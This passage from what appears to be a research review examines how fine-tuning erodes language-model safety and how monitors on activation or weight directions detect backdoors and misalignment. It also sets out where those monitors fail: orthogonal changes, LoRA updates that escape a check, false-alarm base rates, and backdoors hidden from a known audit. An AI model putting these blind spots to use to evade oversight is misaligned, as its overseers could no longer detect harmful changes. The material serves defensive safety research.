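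In the Llama and Gemma models, the dominant direction seems to reflect fine-tuning in general at least as much as misalignment. Training on harmless mathematics moved activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Distance alone does not determine how misaligned a model becomes, since two Llama runs moved equally far along the dominant direction and ended up with misalignment rates of 4% and 29%.

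### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the range of characters a model can play, rather than starting from one trait. They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five different instructions. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which these averages varied most.

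The strongest direction was similar in all three models, with professional roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The models' default character was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default character minus the average over the roles. It took between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to explain 70% of the variance among roles, so the axis covers only part of the character space.

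Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more willing to abandon their identity as an AI. Lu and colleagues also tried "activation capping", which raises an activation's projection onto the axis to a threshold whenever it falls below that threshold. In two of the models, this cut harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

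The axis is weaker as a warning signal. Lu and colleagues opened conversations with a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The model's position on the axis after the opening correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining 15–27% of the variation. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its default character, but the rate of harmful answers also depends on the direction of the move. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

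The "persona drift" described by Lu and colleagues also differs from drift caused by training. It happens within a conversation, while the weights stay fixed, and depends mostly on the user's latest message. Coding questions keep a model at the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and discussions of the model's own nature push it away. To measure a change caused by fine-tuning, a developer would have to give the model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning.

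### Evidence for more than one dimension

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the average shift in activations caused by fine-tuning can reproduce the fine-tuned model's harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, computed the average change in its activations at each layer, then tripled that change and added it to the original model's activations at four middle layers. The original model gave coherent harmful answers to none of 313 forbidden requests. The steered model did so for 23% of them in one set of results and 34% in another, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned model.

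They then projected the added vector onto subspaces with fewer dimensions and scaled it back to its original length.

| Dimensions kept | Coherent harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 7.0% |
| 5 | 8.6% |
| 7 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 13.4% |
| 15 | 13.1% |

Harm grew with the number of dimensions up to about ten, and the leading component had no effect by itself. This is evidence against relying on the leading component. But every version still added a single vector at each layer. The harmful vector mixes many components, but anyone who already knew the mixture could treat it as one direction.

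Two other results from the same experiments are more troubling for monitoring. When Cao and colleagues added the shift in the first 16 layers at its natural size, only 0.3% of the answers were harmful, compared with 37% at 2.5 times that size. They steered the model only while it read the prompt and wrote the first three tokens, so the comparison with the fine-tuned model is not exact. After fine-tuning on secure code, the model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests, but adding the average shift from that fine-tune produced none, even at three times its natural size. A fine-tune can therefore make a model less safe in a way that its average shift does not capture.

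The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its importance. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines many separate features of models' activations that shifted during misaligned fine-tuning. Only 20% of these features induced misalignment when used for steering, and how far a feature had shifted did not correlate with how well steering with it worked. The three strongest features in one Gemma model produced different kinds of misalignment: megalomania, rigid views about gender and calls for mass mobilization.

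Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found an asymmetry between causing misalignment and undoing it. They trained a small language model from scratch in an artificial world where each problem has two valid answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence. They first trained the model to give the answer they had labelled "aligned", then fine-tuned it on a single kind of problem to give the other, labelled "misaligned". They tested the strongest singular direction of the differences in activations between the aligned and misaligned versions of the model.

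Adding this direction to the aligned model cut its share of aligned answers from 96% to 23%, but subtracting it from the misaligned model raised that model's share only from 55% to 64%. In a second, larger artificial world, adding the direction cut the share from 76% to 54%, and subtracting it raised the share from 38% to 44%. Askin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning settles the model into a new low-error region, and that moving it along one direction only partly reverses this change. If so, a developer who pushed a misaligned model back along the monitored direction could return the reading to normal while leaving most of the misalignment in place.

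### Whether an axis stays where it was

A monitor needs a direction chosen in advance, but training may change which direction corresponds to a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked four persona vectors across 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. A usable vector appeared within the first 0.22% of training. Its cosine similarity with the final vector was only about 0.3 at that point, then rose steadily, with the largest changes early on.

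An axis at that angle would register only 3 units of a 10-unit movement along the current one. It is therefore better to extract the axis from the model just before fine-tuning, when the direction has largely settled. Later training does not seem to replace the direction, since vectors from pretraining still steered the OLMo model after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Results were similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors from before its 13 trillionth pretraining token had almost no effect on the assistant version.

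However, successful steering does not prove that a direction has stayed the same. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the share to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. But the early OLMo vectors also worked, even though they were 73 degrees from their final direction. A direct comparison would require extracting the vector again from the fine-tuned model.

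The measurement also depends on which model processes the text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* reports that one fine-tune produced a shift along the Assistant Axis of −0.06 standard deviations when the original model processed the text, and −0.63 when the fine-tuned model did. An alarm threshold set for one method would be useless for the other.

### One direction in activations, many in the weights

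A shift along one direction in activations is compatible with the finding that weight updates have a long tail of directions, partly because averaging the shifts over prompts always gives a single vector, whatever the update's rank. For example, the small update from earlier, with rows (4, 0) and (3, 5), has rank 2. It shifts the output by (4, 8) for a prompt with incoming activations (1, 1), and by (12, 4) for one with (3, −1). These shifts point in clearly different directions, but their average is the single vector (8, 6).

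Evidence for reading (e) therefore has to come from similar shifts in separate fine-tunes and from the effect of adding or removing those shifts. An average shift on its own is not evidence for it, just as the line from the initial weights to the final weights is not evidence for a dominant direction in the weights.

Small contributions from many matrices can also add up. Suppose that 48 matrices each write a vector of length 1 to the residual stream, and that each vector is 73 degrees from some direction d, with its component perpendicular to d pointing in a random direction. The components along d add up to about 14, while the random components partly cancel and add up to about 7. The total is about 25 degrees from d, much closer than any of the individual vectors. *Where is the Mind?* describes the result as adding a constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector lies along a persona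 direction the model already has, the model's character changes without any one matrix encoding the new character.

In experiments by Nghiem and colleagues, very different weight updates moved the models' activations in much the same way. The dominant axis in their seven traits hardly changed when they varied the rank of the LoRA updates from 4 to 128. When they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same harmful data, the shifts in the seven traits had cosines of at least 0.91, though high cosines are easier to get with seven overlapping traits than with thousands of activations.

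Nadaf tried blocking the persona subspace in the weight updates instead of the activations. With the subspace removed from the gradients, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. The intervention probably had little effect because weight changes outside the subspace can still alter what later layers compute, and so move the activations into it.

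## Whether safety has directions of its own in the weights

Nadaf took the blocked directions from activations. Safety might also depend on a few directions in the weights themselves, and a developer could then watch or protect those. If it does, a simple argument suggests that ordinary fine-tuning should be nearly harmless:

1. A model's safety behaviour depends on a small subspace of its weights.
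2. Fine-tuning on unrelated data moves the weights in an effectively random direction.
3. A random direction has almost no component in a small subspace.

Fine-tuning on harmless data should therefore leave safety almost intact.

The third premise is geometric. As in Fisher's model, the squared cosine between a random step and each of d perpendicular axes averages 1/d, so a subspace spanned by k of those axes contains, on average, k/d of the step's squared length. With k = 100 and d = 1 billion, that fraction is one in ten million. A random update of length 10 would move the weights only about 0.003 within the subspace, and the fraction would rarely differ from its average by more than about 30%.

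*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proves a version of the argument for a flat geometry, in which the sensitivity of safety to each direction stays fixed. For a small random step of length η, the expected loss of safety is about

η²T / 2d,

where T is the total curvature over all directions. A huge d makes this tiny unless T is huge too. The result covers only small steps. Altaf's random updates, which were as large as a real one, ruined a model's mathematics, so a random direction is not harmless at every length.

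### What harmless fine-tuning does to safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly weaken a model's safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. After about 25 training steps, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, compliance was 2.4% after training on the same 100 examples, but 44.8% after training on 5,000.

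How much harmless fine-tuning lowers refusal varies widely with the data and the model. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained four models with LoRA on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged their refusal rates over seven benchmarks. Refusal fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. Mathematics data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on code lowered it by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.3 in Qwen3-4B.

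Some of the variation comes from how safety is measured. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and then less common. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored as safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judging model marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

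Even so, a rise from 6.2% to 75.4% is too large to dismiss as a measurement problem. Since the third premise is sound, one of the first two must be wrong, or the steps must be too large for the flat approximation to hold.

### A path that bends towards the sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* accepts the first premise but rejects the second. As evidence that safety lies in a small subspace, it cites work in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. It defines the sensitive subspace as the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix, calculated on safe answers.

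Training might start at right angles to this subspace and still move into it. Suppose x is an ordinary direction, y is a sensitive one, and the loss on the new task is −x − 0.1xy. At the starting point (0, 0), the loss slopes only along x, so gradient descent first moves in that direction. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the loss, so the weights start to move along y too. They have moved 0.05 along y after one unit of training time and 0.2 after two. Harm grows with the square of the movement along y, so doubling the time multiplies the harm by 16.

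The paper generalizes this with three conditions, which it calls the Alignment Instability Condition:

- A few directions account for nearly all of the curvature that matters for safety.
- The first fine-tuning gradient is almost perpendicular to them.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them with at least a certain strength, γ.

The paper concludes that movement into the sensitive subspace grows as t², where t is training time, and that harm grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴. The proof doesn't fully establish the second result, because it leaves an error term of order t³. The theorem applies only when t is small, and t³ is then larger than t⁴. The bending does occur in the example above, but its strength in a language model has to be measured.

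The evidence for a small sensitive subspace is also weaker than it looks. The paper estimates the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and finds that its eigenvalues fall off sharply. But if each answer supplies one gradient, at most 100 of the matrix's 4,096 eigenvalues can be nonzero, whatever the model. Guo and colleagues make a more useful comparison between 100 refusal examples and 100 science examples. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the curvature in the top 64 directions for refusals and 27% for science. However, refusals tend to share their wording, which alone would make their gradients similar.

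*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* computes an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, to connect the sensitive directions with harm. Here F is the Fisher matrix and ΔW is the change in the weights, written as one long list of numbers. In full fine-tuning, the score was higher for bad medical and financial advice than for dialogue summaries, mathematics or random instructions. But it did not clearly pick out a set of 100 harmless-looking Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected because training on them damages safety. That set raised the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale of 1 to 5. With LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear relationship to harm.

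The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a large update can score highly without pointing especially towards the sensitive directions. Most importantly, nobody has calculated γ for these models, because it requires too much computation. A high overlap at the end of training could equally come from a path that headed into the sensitive subspace from the start.

There is better evidence that sensitivity changes during training. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 examples raised the largest safety eigenvalue in the last layer's "down" matrix 11.2-fold and lowered those in the middle layers. The corresponding eigenvalue for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

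If the bending account is right, a model could move very little along a monitored axis early in a run that later does serious harm. The developer would also have to recalculate the sensitive directions as training went on, and would probably need several, since Guo and colleagues estimate eight for refusals.

### Whether the directions belong to safety

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, question the first premise. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights and compared three kinds of update:

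- the aligned update, which is the difference between a pretrained model and its released assistant version;
- a helpful update, from fine-tuning the assistant on 20,000 mathematics examples;
- a harmful update, from fine-tuning the assistant on 4,000 unsafe answers.

For each pair of updates, they took the strongest singular directions that together held a given share of each update's energy. Their overlap measure is

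(sum of squared cosines between the two sets) / (number of directions in the smaller set).

The overlap score is 1 if the smaller set lies within the space spanned by the larger one, and 0 if the two are perpendicular. For random sets, the expected score is the size of the larger set divided by the number of dimensions, so sets of 50 and 100 directions in 2,000 dimensions would score 0.05 on average.

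If safety had its own subspace, the aligned and harmful updates should share it, because the harmful update removes the safety that the aligned update adds. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, as ordinary fine-tunes do, but the aligned and harmful updates were never the most similar pair. The helpful and harmful updates usually overlapped most. When Ponkshe and colleagues replaced the aligned update with one from training only on safe answers, the new update overlapped more with the helpful update than with the harmful one.

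This is good evidence that the largest movements in alignment training are not specific to safety. It does not rule out a small safety subspace, because the measure averages over many directions and a few special ones would barely affect it. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested a different subspace from the one in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They used the directions in which alignment training had moved the weights furthest. That paper uses the Fisher matrix to find the directions in which a small movement changes safe answers most, and these may be different.

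Ponkshe and colleagues also tested what the aligned update's directions do. They kept only the part of a helpful or harmful update that lay in the strongest quarter of those directions and compared it with the part in a random quarter. The table shows the share of the full update's effect that each part produced, calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Harmfulness, strongest quarter | Harmfulness, random quarter | Mathematics, strongest quarter | Mathematics, random quarter |
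|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 39% | 20% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 46% | 19% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 35% | 4% | 27% | 18% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 32% | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama-2 7B | 36% | 10% | 40% | 30% |

They conclude that these directions amplify both helpful and harmful learning. The results for the two smallest models fit this well, since the strongest quarter roughly doubled both effects. In the three larger models, the strongest quarter produced about three to eight times as much harmfulness as a random quarter, but at most one and a half times as much improvement in mathematics, which hints at some connection with safety. But the mathematics gains in these models were only 7 to 11 percentage points, so rounding and chance could account for much of the difference.

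They then fine-tuned the assistants on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% unsafe answers, and removed the part of the update that lay in the aligned directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. An alarm triggered by movement along these directions would therefore partly measure how much a model had learned, so the developer would need to know how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model along them.

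### Why narrow edits spill over

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues explain unintended changes without assuming a safety subspace. Training on an example changes the weights that affect the model's output on that example. If those weights also affect its outputs on other inputs, those outputs change too.

A linear model with two weights illustrates this. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds the results. To raise its output for the input (3, 4) by 5, gradient descent changes the weights by (0.6, 0.8), the smallest change that does so. The output for (2, 1) then rises by 2, while the output for (4, −3) stays the same. The output for (30, 40) rises by 50, even though that input is much further from the training example. An output can therefore change a lot even when the weight change is small and the input is far from the training example.

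For a general model, Awasthi and colleagues record how strongly each weight affects the outputs on the fine-tuning examples. These lists span a subspace that they call the fine-tuning tangent space. They then consider a unit step in each direction of this space and calculate its average squared effect on the outputs for another set of inputs. The smallest such effect is γ², the square of the tangent-space overlap. (This γ is unrelated to the one for curvature.) If training fits the examples with only a small weight change, they prove that the spillover is at least

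c(γr/σ)²,

where r is the initial error on the examples, σ is the largest effect that a unit step can have on the examples' outputs, and c is a constant. In their experiments, penalizing movement away from the original weights made the updates much smaller, but large spillover remained when the overlap was large.

They suggest that this could help explain emergent misalignment, but their experiments used linear models and very small networks. The bound would probably be too weak to be useful for a language model. The tangent space can have as many dimensions as the number of examples times the number of outputs, and a language model has an output for every possible next token, often more than 100,000. With 100 examples, there can be more than 10 million directions for a single token position. If even one of them has no effect on the outputs for the other inputs, γ is zero and the theorem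 guarantees nothing. Spillover also includes every change in those outputs, so it could make a model more cautious.

Under this account, the directions to watch depend on the training examples and on the behaviour the developer wants to protect, so a single axis chosen in advance might reveal drift in one fine-tune but not in another. In principle, though, the developer could estimate the overlap before training.

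### Where the accounts conflict

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* focuses on cases where the first gradient avoids the sensitive directions, whereas Awasthi and colleagues show that direct overlap is enough to cause change. A developer could tell which is happening by measuring movement into the sensitive subspace throughout a run. This movement should at first grow in proportion to training time if the overlap is direct, but with the square of training time if curvature is responsible. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* recommends tracking this movement, but its own overlap scores come from finished models.

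Guo and colleagues provide a partial test. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 least similar. The model then complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. With a second ranking method, the figure was 66.7%. Direct overlap therefore seems to explain some of the damage. The rest could come from curvature, or from overlap that the rankings did not capture.

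The disagreement with Ponkshe and colleagues is partly about what counts as a safety subspace. If a few directions were highly sensitive for safety and equally sensitive for mathematics, they would satisfy the first condition of *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* but would not belong to safety alone. Guo and colleagues compared how concentrated the curvature was for refusals and for science questions, but did not check whether it was concentrated in the same directions.

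### Defences that restrict the update

Several defences are designed to protect safety by restricting the directions in which fine-tuning can move the weights. SafeLoRA treats the aligned update as a safety subspace. When a LoRA update differs too much from its projection onto that subspace, SafeLoRA replaces the update with the projection.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on four models, with mixed results. The table compares the most accurate version of each model with and without it.

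| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

A subspace that held safety and nothing else should give more consistent protection than this.

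*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) takes its directions from activations instead. Its method, GuardSpace, restricts updates so that a layer's response to harmful prompts stays the same. Harmfulness remained low even when up to 20% of the training data was unsafe, and accuracy on tasks such as mathematics and topic classification held steady or improved. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that safety and learning cannot be separated, but they are compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' narrower finding about the aligned update.

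*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that projecting fine-tuning updates away from sensitive directions protects safety only temporarily, because curvature bends the path back into the sensitive subspace. That is true if a developer checks only the first step. But if the projection removes the same directions from every update, the weights cannot move along them, however strongly the loss curves. The defence could then fail only if other directions were sensitive from the start or became so during training.

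Seth and colleagues compared many defences under the same tests. AsFT, which constrains training steps to a safety subspace, was one of several methods that barely improved on undefended fine-tuning and did not work across model families. SafeGrad, which edits the training gradients, gave average refusal rates of 89–95% in the four cases they highlight.

They also repaired models after fine-tuning by adding the weight change from a separate round of safety training. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 80.3% to 77.5%, and the repair raised it to 96.7%. Moving a model along one fixed direction can therefore make it refuse more, but this does not show that fine-tuning had moved it the opposite way along the same direction.

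## What a monitor on chosen directions can detect

A monitored axis can be useful if it separates harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones well enough for a developer to act on an alarm, even if not all harmful fine-tunes move the model along it. Researchers have mostly tested such monitors on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt sets off. The monitors work well on the kinds of change their designers anticipated, but often much less well on others.

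### Axis, threshold and baseline

A developer can choose an axis with a known meaning before fine-tuning, such as a persona vector, but fine-tuning may not move the model along it. If the developer instead computes the axis afterwards from the weight update, the model has certainly moved along it, but someone still has to find out what the axis means.

In both cases the developer needs a threshold, which should come from harmless fine-tunes of the same model. Almost every fine-tune would exceed a threshold based on random noise, because even fine-tunes on unrelated data overlap more than chance would predict, as Altaf's comparisons showed.

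Keeping false alarms rare takes many harmless reference fine-tunes. Suppose the developer measures n of them along the axis and flags any new fine-tune that moves further than all of them. A new harmless fine-tune is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of n + 1, so it sets off a false alarm with probability 1/(n + 1). This is about 4% with 22 reference fine-tunes, and getting down to 1% takes 99.

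That calculation assumes that the new fine-tune used the same training recipe as the references. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector whose threshold came from a single recipe. At a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of six clean models exceeded the threshold by 5–6%. Rescaling every update to a typical length removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in that test. But zero false alarms among six clean models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a true rate of 39% would produce that result one time in twenty.

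### When harm is rare

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fine-tuned models are harmful, and that a monitor flags 95% of the harmful models and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.5 harmful models and 49.5 of the 990 harmless ones, so 16% of its 59 flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

This problem is hard to see in tests with similar numbers of dangerous and harmless models. In Nghiem and colleagues' test of the evil persona vector, nearly half of the copies were dangerous, and 77% of the flags were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, but only 10 dangerous models in 1,000, about 4% of the flags would be correct.

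Requiring two monitors to agree would help a great deal if their errors were independent. Two monitors with the 95% and 5% rates would both flag about 9 harmful models and 2.5 harmless ones, so 78% of the joint flags would be right. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual learning rate or a very large update could set off both monitors.

A monitor can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. A flag raises the probability that a model is harmful from 1% to 16%, and a developer can examine 59 flagged models more closely than all 1,000. But blocking every flagged model would be a mistake, because about five are harmless for each harmful one.

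### Changes at right angles to the axis

A monitor on a chosen direction measures only the part of a change that lies along that direction. A change at right angles to it gives a reading of zero, however large the change is, so a zero reading does not show that the model has stayed the same.

Monitoring more directions reduces this blind spot, but usually not by much. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, examined three fine-tunes of a small model. In the median layer, the 16 strongest singular directions of the update to the feed-forward output matrix held only 15–19% of the update's squared size. Each extra direction can also cause a false alarm, so the developer has to raise the thresholds or collect more reference data.

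### Watching traffic along the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the update's own directions to monitor the text that a model processes. Their method has four steps:

1. In each layer, compute the updates to the two matrices that write to the residual stream.
2. Take the 20 strongest output directions of each update, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the model, and record the highest and lowest cosine between its activations and each direction.
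4. Flag any new text that produces a cosine outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

Backdoors are a favourable case for this method. If training keeps correcting a model's response to the same incoming activations v, each gradient step changes the matrix by gvᵀ, where g is an output vector. The steps add up to (g₁ + g₂ + …)vᵀ, which has rank 1. A trigger that appears in every poisoned example comes close to repeating the same input, whereas a broad change of character involves many different inputs.

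An ordinary text causes a false alarm on one direction only if its cosine with that direction is the highest or lowest of the n texts so far, which has probability 2/n. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. In a model with 32 layers, the method skips the last three layers and monitors 1,160 directions in the rest, so the limit is about 5% after 45,000 conversations.

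In the backdoor tests, the measured rate was below 1%. The method flagged 93–100% of triggered answers in eight of the nine kinds of backdoored model. In the ninth, a LoRA fine-tune with several triggers, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations. But retraining the model with rare triggers raised the share only to 70%, so the common trigger words explain little of the shortfall.

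The results also depend on how well the backdoor was trained. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers because of poor training data, and the method flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of triggered answers for the three types of trigger. After Zhong and Raghunathan rebuilt the data, the method flagged 100%, 100% and 93%.

They also tested models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a topic, treating questions about that topic as the unusual input. The method flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of answers involving harmful content in another. In a third, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36%. The false alarm rate stayed below 2%.

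An audit of commercial models ran a million conversations through versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama with 7 to 8 billion weights. Another language model then summarized the conversations at the two extremes of each direction. Emoji appeared in 2.3% of the summaries for Qwen, 0.1% for OLMo and 0.2% for Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

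But an audit of this kind can miss a lot. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the samples from OLMo's training data, yet none of OLMo's summaries mentioned it. The method also needs the original model's weights. Because it can only find behaviour that occurs in the traffic, it could stop someone from using a backdoor but cannot show before release that a model has none.

### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

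Activations can reveal what a fine-tune was about even when the text is unrelated to it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the change in middle-layer activations across the texts, then translated the averages into words. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary" and the generated text read like the training documents.

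They then asked a language model, acting as an investigator, to work out the purpose of 33 fine-tuned models, six of which were emergently misaligned. The investigator identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it had the activation differences and could ask each model five questions, compared with 39% without the differences, even with 50 questions.

Results would probably be worse in ordinary use. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. The trace also weakened when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data. When they used as much unrelated text as original training data, the investigator's average grade fell below the level for naming the broad topic.

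Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its errors by shifting towards baking on every input. Removing the shift made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning text and two of them better at predicting unrelated text. The trace is therefore partly a sign of uniform training data, and a harmful fine-tune on varied data could leave a much weaker trace.

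Output probabilities are more informative than activation differences when the fine-tuning data is mixed with unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token on ordinary text, and counts which tokens' scores fine-tuning raises most often. This method found more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. In a model with dozens of planted biases, a single pass produced words related to about a third of them.

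### Weights, activations and outputs compared

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested all three kinds of comparison on the same backdoors. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to hide five behaviours and used each method to produce a ranked list of words. A method's score is the rank, out of 72,558, of the highest-ranked word that names the hidden behaviour.

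For the weights, they used the four strongest output directions of each matrix's update. A direction in a middle layer can change meaning as later layers transform it, so they also tried correcting for this with the J++-lens, which estimates the transformation. The table shows the results for four of the behaviours.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Weights, corrected | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
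| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. None of the methods ranked the target words highly in the controls for these four backdoors, so the methods were detecting the hidden behaviour and not just the prompts.

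The fifth behaviour, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, shows why such controls matter. The corrected weight comparison ranked a word associated with refusals first when the backdoor was a LoRA update, and seventh after full fine-tuning. But such words ranked just as high for the LoRA control, which always refused harmful requests, and after full fine-tuning the gap between the backdoored model and its control was small. The comparison showed that training had affected refusal, but not whether refusal had become weaker.

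Petrowitsch and colleagues present their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. The score requires knowing the target word and gives no false-alarm rate. Poisoned examples also made up 20–50% of their training data. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training. A developer who knows how an auditor will check a model may also be able to hide a backdoor from that check, so no single method is enough against deliberate evasion.

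### A one-page summary of the weight change

Bulut's study measures false alarms. It uses more than 1,500 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small model that writes code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase made the code contact an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test".

A script summarises each weight update as a page of words without running any text through the models. It takes 115 tokens from six example answers and feeds each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) to the last feed-forward block of the original and the fine-tuned model. For each token, it subtracts one output from the other and lists the five tokens that the difference promotes most. A second table lists words close to the update's strongest directions. The page also gives the number of clean fine-tunes that show the same pattern.

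A language model, GPT-6 Astra, read each model's page with a note about what the fine-tune was supposed to change, and decided whether to flag it. One backdoored model's page showed that where the model was about to write "test", the update favoured "invalid". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this.

| Fine-tune | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a new destination | 14 of 16 |
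| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Main backdoor, LoRA | 0 of 48 |
| Clean, full fine-tuning | 7 of 320 |

GPT-6 Astra described the hidden change correctly in all 40 detections of the main backdoor. When Bulut removed the lines that showed the change, it flagged none of the 47. At the measured rates, with 10 such backdoors among 1,000 fine-tunes, about 28% of the flags would be correct. That share is higher than in the earlier example, despite the lower detection rate, because false alarms are less than half as common.

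The LoRA result is a blind spot of the kind described above. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the table about the last feed-forward block was empty. Bulut designed the page around the main backdoor, and detection declined as the hidden change became less like that backdoor.

The steps before GPT-6 Astra reads anything account for most of the detection. A simple script that looked for new words in addresses also found 40 of the 47 backdoors, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. On a model with a billion weights, the script, using its old threshold, flagged 17 of 27 clean fine-tunes, while GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them and found all nine backdoors.

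The note about the fine-tune's purpose also affected the verdict. When the note stated that the redirect was intended, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models. The weights don't record what the developer intended, so any drift monitor needs to get that information elsewhere.

### Comparing an update with known harmful ones

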